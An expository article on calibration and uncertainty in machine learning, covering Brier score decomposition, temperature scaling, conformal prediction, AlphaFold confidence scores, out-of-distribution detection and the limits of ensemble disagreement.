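- Resolution is Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)². It is large if the event is much more frequent after some forecasts than after others.
- Reliability is Σ wᵢ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)². Despite its name it measures an error, the squared gap between stated probability and frequency, and a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.

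Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Rainy days in each group | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% on all 200 days | 60 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 | 45 and 15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Guessing | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 | 15 and 45 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
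| Exaggerating | 99% on 50 days, 1% on 150 | 45 and 15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.098 |

The informed and guessing forecasters state the same probabilities equally often, so their forecasts are equally sharp. Only the rain record shows that the informed forecaster has a resolution of 0.12 and the guessing one has none. The exaggerating forecaster has the same information as the informed one and makes sharper forecasts but scores slightly worse.

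The base-rate forecaster's score always equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The guessing forecaster fails this test and would score better by stating 30% every day.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) reviews and rearranges another decomposition, which shows how sharpness affects the Brier score. If the average forecast matches the base rate, the score equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance. Moving forecasts away from the base rate increases their variance, which adds 0.12 to the scores of both the informed and the guessing forecaster. The covariance term lowers the informed forecaster's score by 0.24 but doesn't change the guessing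 forecaster's, because the guesses don't covary with the rain.

Some papers use "sharpness" for quantities that depend on outcomes. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that resolution is also called the sharpness term. Resolution and sharpness coincide when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because each stated probability then equals the frequency in its group, so resolution can be computed from the forecasts alone. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) finds that minimising loss and maximising sharpness are equivalent for such forecasts. This equivalence requires strict calibration, meaning that the outcomes following any given forecast have the distribution it stated. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that pass a weaker calibration check but have a lower average variance than the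 ideal forecaster's.

The same split can be applied to the study in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on 87 open conjectures. It solved 10% of them, so the uncertainty term is 0.093, and a constant forecast of 10% would have achieved a Brier score of 0.093. Over the five bands of stated probability, the resolution is about 0.010 and the reliability term is about 0.267, roughly three quarters of the actual Brier score of 0.351. The forecasts carried a little information, but their inflated level raised the Brier score by about 27 times as much as that information lowered it.

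### How training sharpens predictions without adding knowledge

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the average log loss over the training examples. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. That class gets a probability of 87%, so the loss is 0.143, using natural logarithms. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again gives 99.97% and 0.0003. Each doubling leaves the answer unchanged and adds no information about the image, but the loss keeps falling and never reaches zero.

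If an image has the same logits but the second class is correct, the same two doublings raise the loss from 2.1 to 4.0 and then to 8.0. Training on such misclassified images would keep the logits small, but a large network eventually classifies almost all its training images correctly, so few of them remain. Guo and colleagues point out that training can then still reduce the loss by raising confidence.

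Guo and colleagues saw the effect in a variant of the 110-layer network whose overconfidence they reported in 2017. For a period after they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the log loss on test images got worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the right class more often, but its probabilities were becoming less accurate. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these factors caused the poor calibration.

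Their result describes the networks of 2017. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found no general trend toward worse calibration in newer or more accurate image classifiers, and identified architecture as a major factor. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that three newer classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. The study did not isolate the cause, and the pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where ConvNeXt and another convolutional network were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

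Classifiers can also be overconfident without memorising the training set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, is inherently overconfident even with few parameters and a large dataset. In language models, later stages of training can also change calibration.

### One temperature for every answer

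Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax. They choose the T that minimises the log loss on labelled examples held out from training, keeping the network's weights fixed. A T above 1 flattens the predictive distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 87% to 67%. Because T is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, so the chosen class and the accuracy don't change.

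Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. It reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues report a drop from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt. But a temperature that suits one set of images can worsen calibration on another. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, another of the newer classifiers, by 0.034.

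Temperature scaling also cannot single out individual confident errors. Suppose the sorting machine only has to distinguish 1s from 7s, and it reads a foreign 1 as a 7 with 99% confidence. With T = 2 that confidence falls to 91%, but so does the confidence of every 7 that it correctly read at 99%. With two classes, the order of the answers by confidence does not change, so a clerk who has time to check the 50 least certain envelopes will get the same 50 as before. With more classes the order can shift a little, because confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, but T is the same for every envelope and so contains no information about any particular one. Temperature scaling can bring the exaggerating forecaster's Brier score down to that of the informed one. It helps the guessing forecaster much less, because a higher T moves the forecasts towards 50% rather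 than towards the base rate of 30%. The best single temperature gives forecasts of 60% and 40%, with a Brier score of 0.24, still worse than the 0.21 for always stating the base rate.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of an interval. *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, an online notebook last updated in February 2026, describes it as "probably where I'd start in any actual application". In its simplest form, a 90% interval for a temperature forecast takes three steps:

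1. Run the trained network on 99 labelled days that it did not see in training, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 3.1 degrees.
3. For a new day, report the network's forecast plus or minus 3.1 degrees.

If the days are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new day's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so at most 3.1 degrees. The 90% chance does not depend on the network or on the shape of the error distribution. For a classifier, the same method produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with the chosen probability.

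The 90% is an average over possible calibration days and new days, not a guarantee for any one input or group. Like calibration, coverage can be right on average but wrong for a subgroup. If coverage is 95% for 900 domestic envelopes and 45% for 100 foreign ones, the average is still 90%. If foreign mail later becomes more common, the new envelopes are no longer exchangeable with the calibration sample, and even overall coverage can fall below 90%.

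A narrow interval is not evidence of accuracy either. The three steps above give every day's interval the same width. A common refinement varies the width by dividing each past error by the network's σ for that day before sorting, then multiplying the result by σ for the new day. The guarantee holds even if σ is unrelated to how hard a day is to predict, because the method makes all the intervals wide enough to compensate. The narrowest quarter of the intervals could contain the outcome 72% of the time and the rest 96%, and the average would still be 90%. A tester therefore has to measure the coverage of narrow intervals separately to find out whether they deserve more trust.

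### AlphaFold's most confident predictions

Biologists have checked AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, in this way. For each amino acid in the chain, or residue, AlphaFold reports a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) laid predictions over crystallographic structures and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its experimental position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Predicted positions that are off by more than 2 or 3 Å are often of limited use, for instance to a chemist fitting a drug molecule into a protein.

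| Confidence score | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score clearly distinguishes more accurate predictions from less accurate ones, since large errors become steadily more common as it falls. But 86% of the residues scored above 90, so by these figures the most confident group contained about two thirds of the large errors. The errors also had a much longer tail than a normal distribution, and Terwilliger and colleagues advise reporting the median and the share of very large errors instead of a standard deviation.

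Some of the 10% is not due to errors by AlphaFold. When the same protein crystallises in two different forms, 5% of the residues differ by more than 2 Å. The confidence score also predicts local accuracy, so a section of the protein can score highly if its internal structure is right, even if it is in the wrong position relative to the rest. DeepMind had found the score to be an unbiased predictor of this, with a correlation of 0.76. A user who reads "above 90" as "within 2 Å of the true position" is therefore using the score to judge something it was not trained to predict.

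*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) finds the same difficulty in scores for how well two proteins fit together. The scores rank good and bad predictions well, but they overstate the success rate if read as probabilities. A single score also cannot be both the probability of meeting a lenient quality standard and the probability of meeting a strict one. For each standard, the paper fits a separate rising curve from score to observed success rate. This corrects the probabilities and keeps the ranking, except where different scores get the same probability.

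Selecting confident predictions does not always improve accuracy. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the change in a protein's shape after a mutation. Keeping only structures with a confidence score of at least 90 did not improve the match between predicted and measured changes, and it made the match worse for the mutations with the largest effects.

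*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compared AlphaFold's confidence with its accuracy, measured against experimental structures, for 100 proteins that had no close relatives in the training data. Across proteins, the correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, depending on the version of AlphaFold and on whether the protein had one chain or several. Confidence was much less useful for choosing among predictions for the same protein. AlphaFold normally produces five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence. The top-ranked structure was the most accurate only 16% to 35% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. A wrong choice reduced similarity to the experimental structure by an average of about 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and by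 0.17 in the worst case.

AlphaFold 3's confidence in single-chain proteins also correlated at 0.39 with the protein's similarity to the closest structure available before the training cutoff. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence partly reflects familiarity. The correlation alone does not show that the confidence is misplaced, since predictions may be more accurate when the model could learn from a similar structure.

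## Does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs?

Calibration curves, temperature scaling and conformal intervals all depend on labelled examples that resemble the inputs the network will receive. A network in use also receives inputs from sources other than that of its training data, such as scans from another hospital or letters from abroad. These are out-of-distribution inputs, or foreign inputs for short. If uncertainty shows what a network has not learned, it should rise on them.

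### A new style or a new class

In covariate shift, the input changes but its label still applies. A digit 1 with a long upstroke may look unlike anything in the sorting machine's training data, but it is still a 1, so one of the machine's ten outputs is right. Blurred photographs and scans from a new device are other examples. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the network has never seen. Canadian postcodes contain letters, for example, and none of the ten outputs is right for an image of a K.

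Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set different standards for covariate shift and for new classes. As covariate shift grows, uncertainty should rise in step with the error rate, so a network that still reads blurred digits correctly may stay confident. When inputs come from a class the network was not trained on, every answer is wrong, so entropy should be high for all of them.

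### Foreign is not the same as wrong

Suppose the sorting machine misreads 50 of 1,000 domestic letters and 30 of 100 letters from abroad. A perfect detector of foreign letters would send those 100 to the clerk. The clerk would find 30 of the 80 errors, check 70 letters that the machine had read correctly, and never see the 50 misread domestic ones. If the goal is to catch errors, it is good for the machine to be confident about a foreign letter it reads correctly.

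According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), rejecting valid answers makes a system less available, and accepting errors on familiar-looking inputs can be catastrophic where safety is at stake. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports that most research on unfamiliar inputs has the stated aim of catching a classifier's failures but tests only whether a method detects the shift in inputs.

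Whether a false alarm counts as a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested a range of detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. All of them distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones much better when the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. Flagging a misclassified familiar image is a mistake in a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it helps a user who wants to find the network's errors.

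In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied both detection tasks using only the network's confidence. They found that confidence tended to be lower for wrong answers and for unfamiliar inputs than for right answers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still describes testing the two tasks together as more realistic but under-explored.

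Studies of unfamiliar inputs often report two measures. The first is the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. The second is the miss rate, the share of foreign inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A detector with no information has a miss rate of 95%, because it accepts foreign inputs as often as familiar ones.

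### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared a plain network with six ways of improving its uncertainty estimates: temperature scaling, dropout at prediction time, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference (which fits a simple distribution over the network's weights), and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply only to the last layer. The main image tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities, giving 80 altered versions of each test set.

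Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as image distortions grew stronger, whichever method they used. Good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, kept the calibration error low on clean and slightly distorted images, but the error rose steeply with stronger distortion. If distortion cuts accuracy from 90% to 50% without changing the size of the logits, a temperature fitted to clean images leaves average confidence near 90%. When they randomly replaced some of the categories in a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

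Ensembles held up best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or strong distortion, so extra capacity does not explain the ensembles' advantage. The two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network on distorted images. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary handwritten digits but by far the best on heavily rotated or shifted ones. It was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

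Results were mixed on inputs wholly unlike the training data. Most of the digit classifiers gave very low entropy on images from notMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, and so were, in the paper's words, "confidently wrong about completely OOD data". But networks that sorted newsgroup posts by topic mostly gave the highest entropy on text from an unrelated collection and the next highest on posts about unfamiliar topics. Entropy often rises on foreign inputs, but a user cannot count on this for a new network and a new kind of input.

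*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also finds that calibration on clean data is a poor guide to calibration under shift, in newer networks that analyse satellite images. Networks pretrained on satellite images were about as accurate under distortion as those pretrained on general photographs. But when researchers trained only a final linear layer on top, the networks pretrained on satellite images had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity, and they were overconfident in every one.

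### Why a network can be certain far from its data

For one common type of network there is a proof that confidence climbs towards 100% far from the training data. Many networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a straight ray. The proof has four steps:

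1. As long as the same units are active, every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a region with flat sides and no dents, and the number of regions is finite.
2. A straight line cannot leave such a region and come back to it. The ray therefore crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The class with the steepest slope takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
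4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum is over the other classes and each gap is the leader's margin over one of them. As the gaps grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

With two classes and a gap between their logits equal to the distance along the ray, the confidence is 73% at distance 1, 88% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 5 and 99.995% at distance 10. This happens even if no training example lies near the ray. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve the gaps, so the network would reach 99.995% at distance 20. The result holds for almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights throughout the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

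Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. To test how much these bounds reduce confidence, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, over 98% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

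Medical measurements have no built-in limits, so a faulty device or a typing mistake can record an absurd value. To imitate such errors, *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most methods, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records fell well below 0.5 as the factor grew, which means that uncertainty was usually lower on corrupted records than on genuine ones. Averaging several models widened the region of low confidence between the classes but left large confident regions beyond it. Two simple models of the input data, which did not predict survival, detected the corruption.

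Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of training and tested whether uncertainty scores could identify them. Newborns stood out, but hardly any other group did. The scores were barely better than chance at recognising emergency admissions, even though the networks predicted death less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 overall. By contrast, records from a different collection of hospitals barely overlapped with the training data, yet the networks still predicted mortality well for those patients. A detector that flagged all of them would have withheld mostly sound predictions.

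### Repairs and their limits

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to make half of each training batch noise images, on which the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence and trains on that instead. This reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26% and its miss rate from 78% to 12%, without reducing accuracy on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different categories, average confidence stayed at 76% and the miss rate at about 71%. The theorem still applied, because a finite factor could still bring noise to 99.9% confidence, although that factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

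Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real images from other collections. A related method adds an extra output, "none of these", and trains it on such images. Neither method changes what happens very far from the training data, where the logit of some familiar class can still grow fastest. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) address this by computing the extra class's logit from the squares of the network's features (the activations in its second-to-last layer). If the features double, the ordinary logits roughly double but the extra one roughly quadruples, so it eventually overtakes them all.

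They compared miss rates for CIFAR-10 networks on noise scaled up 10,000 times and on six more realistic test sets, two of which were also noise:

| Method | Far-away noise missed | Realistic sets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 51% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
| Density of features | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% |

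The 20% in the third row averages five runs with very different results. The last method does well on both tests, but its performance on realistic images depends on 300,000 additional training images. It also missed 26% when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set.

The "density of features" method belongs to a family that ignores the predicted probabilities and measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features z it is

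d(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ describes how the features normally vary around those averages. A deviation in a direction where features hardly ever vary counts for more than an equal deviation where they vary a lot. Distance grows without limit far from the data, which explains the 0% in the table. Closer in, everything depends on whether the features differ between familiar and foreign images.

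Architecture can help too. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored training examples, give all classes almost equal probabilities far from those examples, because all the responses fade to zero. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, keeps the later logits bounded and so prevents confidence from tending to 1. The bound may still be loose, since with two classes a maximum logit gap of 10 allows 99.995% confidence.

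Bayesian last layers put a probability distribution over the final weights. In the two-class example, where the gap equals the distance, suppose that the slope is uncertain and normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Far away, the gap is then either very positive or very negative, depending on the sign of the slope. The slope is positive with 84% probability, so the averaged confidence levels off at 84% instead of tending to 100%. But more training data narrows the distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit is 99.997%, so the overconfidence barely falls. Rashid and colleagues note that Bayesian networks do not guarantee the best confidence far away, and that a later method that does was designed mainly for distant inputs, with nearby ones a secondary concern.

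### Which label, or which source?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a better network or a better score would not make uncertainty a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs, a possibility the ReLU theorem leaves open. A classifier's probabilities concern which of its labels fits an input, not whether the input came from a different source. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may be familiar even though its label is uncertain. A cat-and-dog classifier may also confidently label an unfamiliar image, such as an aeroplane, if the image happens to have a feature the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

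Their experiments showed both cases. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, and networks are rightly less certain about them. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. Its training had never required it to learn anything that distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

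Li and colleagues then measured the miss rates of 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of foreign images. The average was 66.5% with confidence as the score, and over 60% with entropy and two other scores based on the logits. On the hardest set, a standard older network (ResNet-50) missed 77% of the images, and the largest network, pretrained on images from across the internet, missed 56%. An uninformative detector would miss 95%, so uncertainty does help somewhat to identify foreign images. But most of them still went undetected, and any confident label they received was wrong because they belonged to none of the thousand classes.

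BART, a language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another, did worse. It was right on 96% of familiar pairs, but its uncertainty failed to flag 95% to 96% of pairs from a collection based on image captions as unfamiliar, so it gave essentially no information about where a pair came from. For a second collection, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text reports a miss rate above 92%, but its detailed results give 83% to 88%. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and BART may have answered many of the unflagged pairs correctly. The 95% figure measures failure to detect a pair's source, so it is weak evidence of how many errors a user would face.

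Measuring distance between features does not avoid the problem. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs had almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To test how well the features of larger networks separate familiar from foreign images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both. Even this classifier made errors on the harder sets, although it had foreign examples that a real detector would lack. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of foreign images will arrive.

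### Epistemic uncertainty and familiar data

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to extend this argument to epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to reflect what the model has not learned. If a Bayesian classifier had unlimited data about its familiar classes, its distribution over weights would shrink to a single point. Models sampled from that distribution would all agree, so the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, would be zero everywhere and could not be used to detect foreign inputs.

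They found that a Bayesian last layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting foreign images as the amount of training data increased, until its detection approached that of an ordinary network. The narrowing slope in the two-class example has the same effect. This is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes less able to detect foreign inputs as it learns more about familiar ones.

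Epistemic measures can still be useful when the training set is fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), which cites the criticism by Li and colleagues, compared three such measures on CIFAR-10 networks. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, although this may depend on the kind of shift. The best measure for deciding which answers to withhold was the one matched to the loss the user cares about. The method also matters. In an ImageNet comparison, *probly* (2026) found that evidential models, which try to express epistemic uncertainty with a single network, were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

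### Outlier exposure and the "none of these" class

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unusual inputs, improved detection on most of the new-class test sets that Li and colleagues tried. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. The training also made networks worse at recognising unusual versions of familiar classes, with accuracy on altered images falling by more than 10%.

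Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that outlier exposure gave some of the best calibration on distorted CIFAR-10 images. The two results are compatible because a network that loses accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence falls as well. Giving up accuracy for better calibration may be acceptable when a human can review doubtful cases, but accuracy matters more to someone driving in fog.

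An extra class for "everything else" has to cover many different kinds of thing. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method suits a factory that knows which foreign objects turn up on its conveyor belt, but Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where the unexpected inputs are different each time.

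### Likelihood as an alarm

Generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their own training data. Rejecting inputs with low likelihood can therefore miss unfamiliar ones, even though a generative model seems a more natural detector because it learns the distribution of the inputs themselves.

Li and colleagues explain why even a perfect model of familiar inputs is not enough to detect foreign ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs come from the same distribution centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally likely under the familiar distribution, so a threshold on likelihood can't separate them. But 2 is 7.4 times as likely under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. This ratio is the useful quantity, and computing it requires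 some idea of what foreign inputs look like.

An input can also have a high likelihood without being typical. In a normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the most likely point is the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 32 standard deviations away from it. Similarly, a uniformly grey image can have a high likelihood but be unlike any real photograph. Some detectors therefore test whether an input is typical. Li and colleagues object that someone still has to choose which property to test, such as the input's distance from the centre or its average value, and that a detector will flag different inputs depending on the choice.

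Better generative models were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As Li and colleagues deliberately degraded a model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, did very badly at detecting photographs of textures, which it could reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

### What pretraining changes

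The best evidence that unfamiliar inputs can be detected comes from large networks pretrained on broad collections of images or text. The plain network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in 2018 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.72. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil reached 0.943 on the same pair of datasets in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, without adjusting its weights or using class labels. Across 59 combinations of network and task, detection generally improved with the quality of the features. In the largest networks, a simple Mahalanobis distance did about as well as a more elaborate detector.

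This shows that good features can reveal many foreign inputs. Li and colleagues accept this too, and recommend extensive pretraining, which they found usually helps. But it doesn't show that the classifier's entropy can do the same, because Barkley and colleagues' detectors measure how unusual an input is compared with a reference set and play no part in choosing the label. The "foreign" images may also not be new to the pretrained network. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in models whose pretraining had included the larger collection from which the foreign test images came.

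One study tested twelve networks of different sizes. On the hardest set of unfamiliar inputs, larger networks had features that were only slightly more useful for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Even with the largest network, a linear classifier trained with access to unfamiliar examples scored more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC, and practical detectors scored lower still.

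Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings with documents, text and images. A classifier trained on labelled foreign examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can exaggerate the problem. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The test counted memos as foreign, but the training data included memos, so it was correct to score them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

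The hardest test so far uses images from ImageNet's own validation set. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined images that a recent re-annotation could not assign to any of the thousand classes. They confirmed that 655 of them show something else, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector had a miss rate below 51%. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the lowest miss rate was 64%, with a very large version of DINOv3, and the highest was 80%, with ResNet-50.

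These images are an extreme selection, since human annotators had already mistaken them for a familiar class, and more than half show a close relative of that class. One of the strongest classifiers missed them at 3.8 times the rate it missed images in NINCO, a popular set of images from outside ImageNet. Pretraining thus helps most with plainly different inputs and least with near relatives of a known class, where a wrong label is most believable. Specialised subjects are another weakness. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that detectors based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, generally did worse than specialised detectors on an industrial image task.

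It is unclear which inputs are unfamiliar to large language models, because their training sets are vast and often secret. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* notes this problem and instead uses image classifiers to test whether its measure of epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.

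## Why does disagreement within an ensemble miss some errors?

Ensembles held up best on most measures in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but disagreement among their members, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, misses errors that all the members share. It measures how far the members' answers are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If the post office trains five sorting machines on the same domestic letters, and all five read a foreign 1 as a 7 with 99% confidence, their disagreement is zero.

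### Noise, bias and variance

For numerical predictions, a standard result in statistics makes this precise. Suppose the true relationship is y = f(x) plus noise with variance σ²(x), and training produces a prediction f̂(x). That prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set and on random choices during training. Imagine repeating the whole process many times, with new data each time, and call the average prediction f̄(x). The expected squared error at x is then

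E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

An ensemble estimates the variance term from the spread of its members around their own average. The true function f appears only in the bias term, so the spread doesn't measure how far that average is from f. Forecasts of 18, 18, 22 and 22 degrees have a variance of 4 whether the true average is 20 degrees or 30, but the squared error of their mean is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. Adding more members doesn't remove this error if their forecasts are also about 10 degrees too low.

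### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with negligible noise, and a model fits a straight line to 10,000 points drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1. The model also estimates one noise level for the whole range from the size of its errors. The curve is symmetrical, so the best line is flat, at the average value of x², which is 1/3.

| x | True value | Prediction | Error | Epistemic standard deviation | Fitted noise (standard deviation) |
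|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.006 | 0.30 |

The fitted noise variance is the average squared miss, 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard formula for the uncertainty of the line at x = 0 divides 0.30 by the square root of 10,000, giving 0.003. The actual error there is more than a hundred times larger. If an ensemble were trained on this one dataset, the disagreement between its members would be zero, because only one line fits the data best and every member would reach it from any starting point.

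All the error in this example is bias, but it appears in the model's output as noise. A parabola would predict the measurements almost perfectly, yet someone reading the output would conclude that they scatter by about 0.30 and that no model could predict them better. More data would not help the line. With a million points, the epistemic standard deviation at x = 0 would fall to 0.0003, but the error would still be 0.33.

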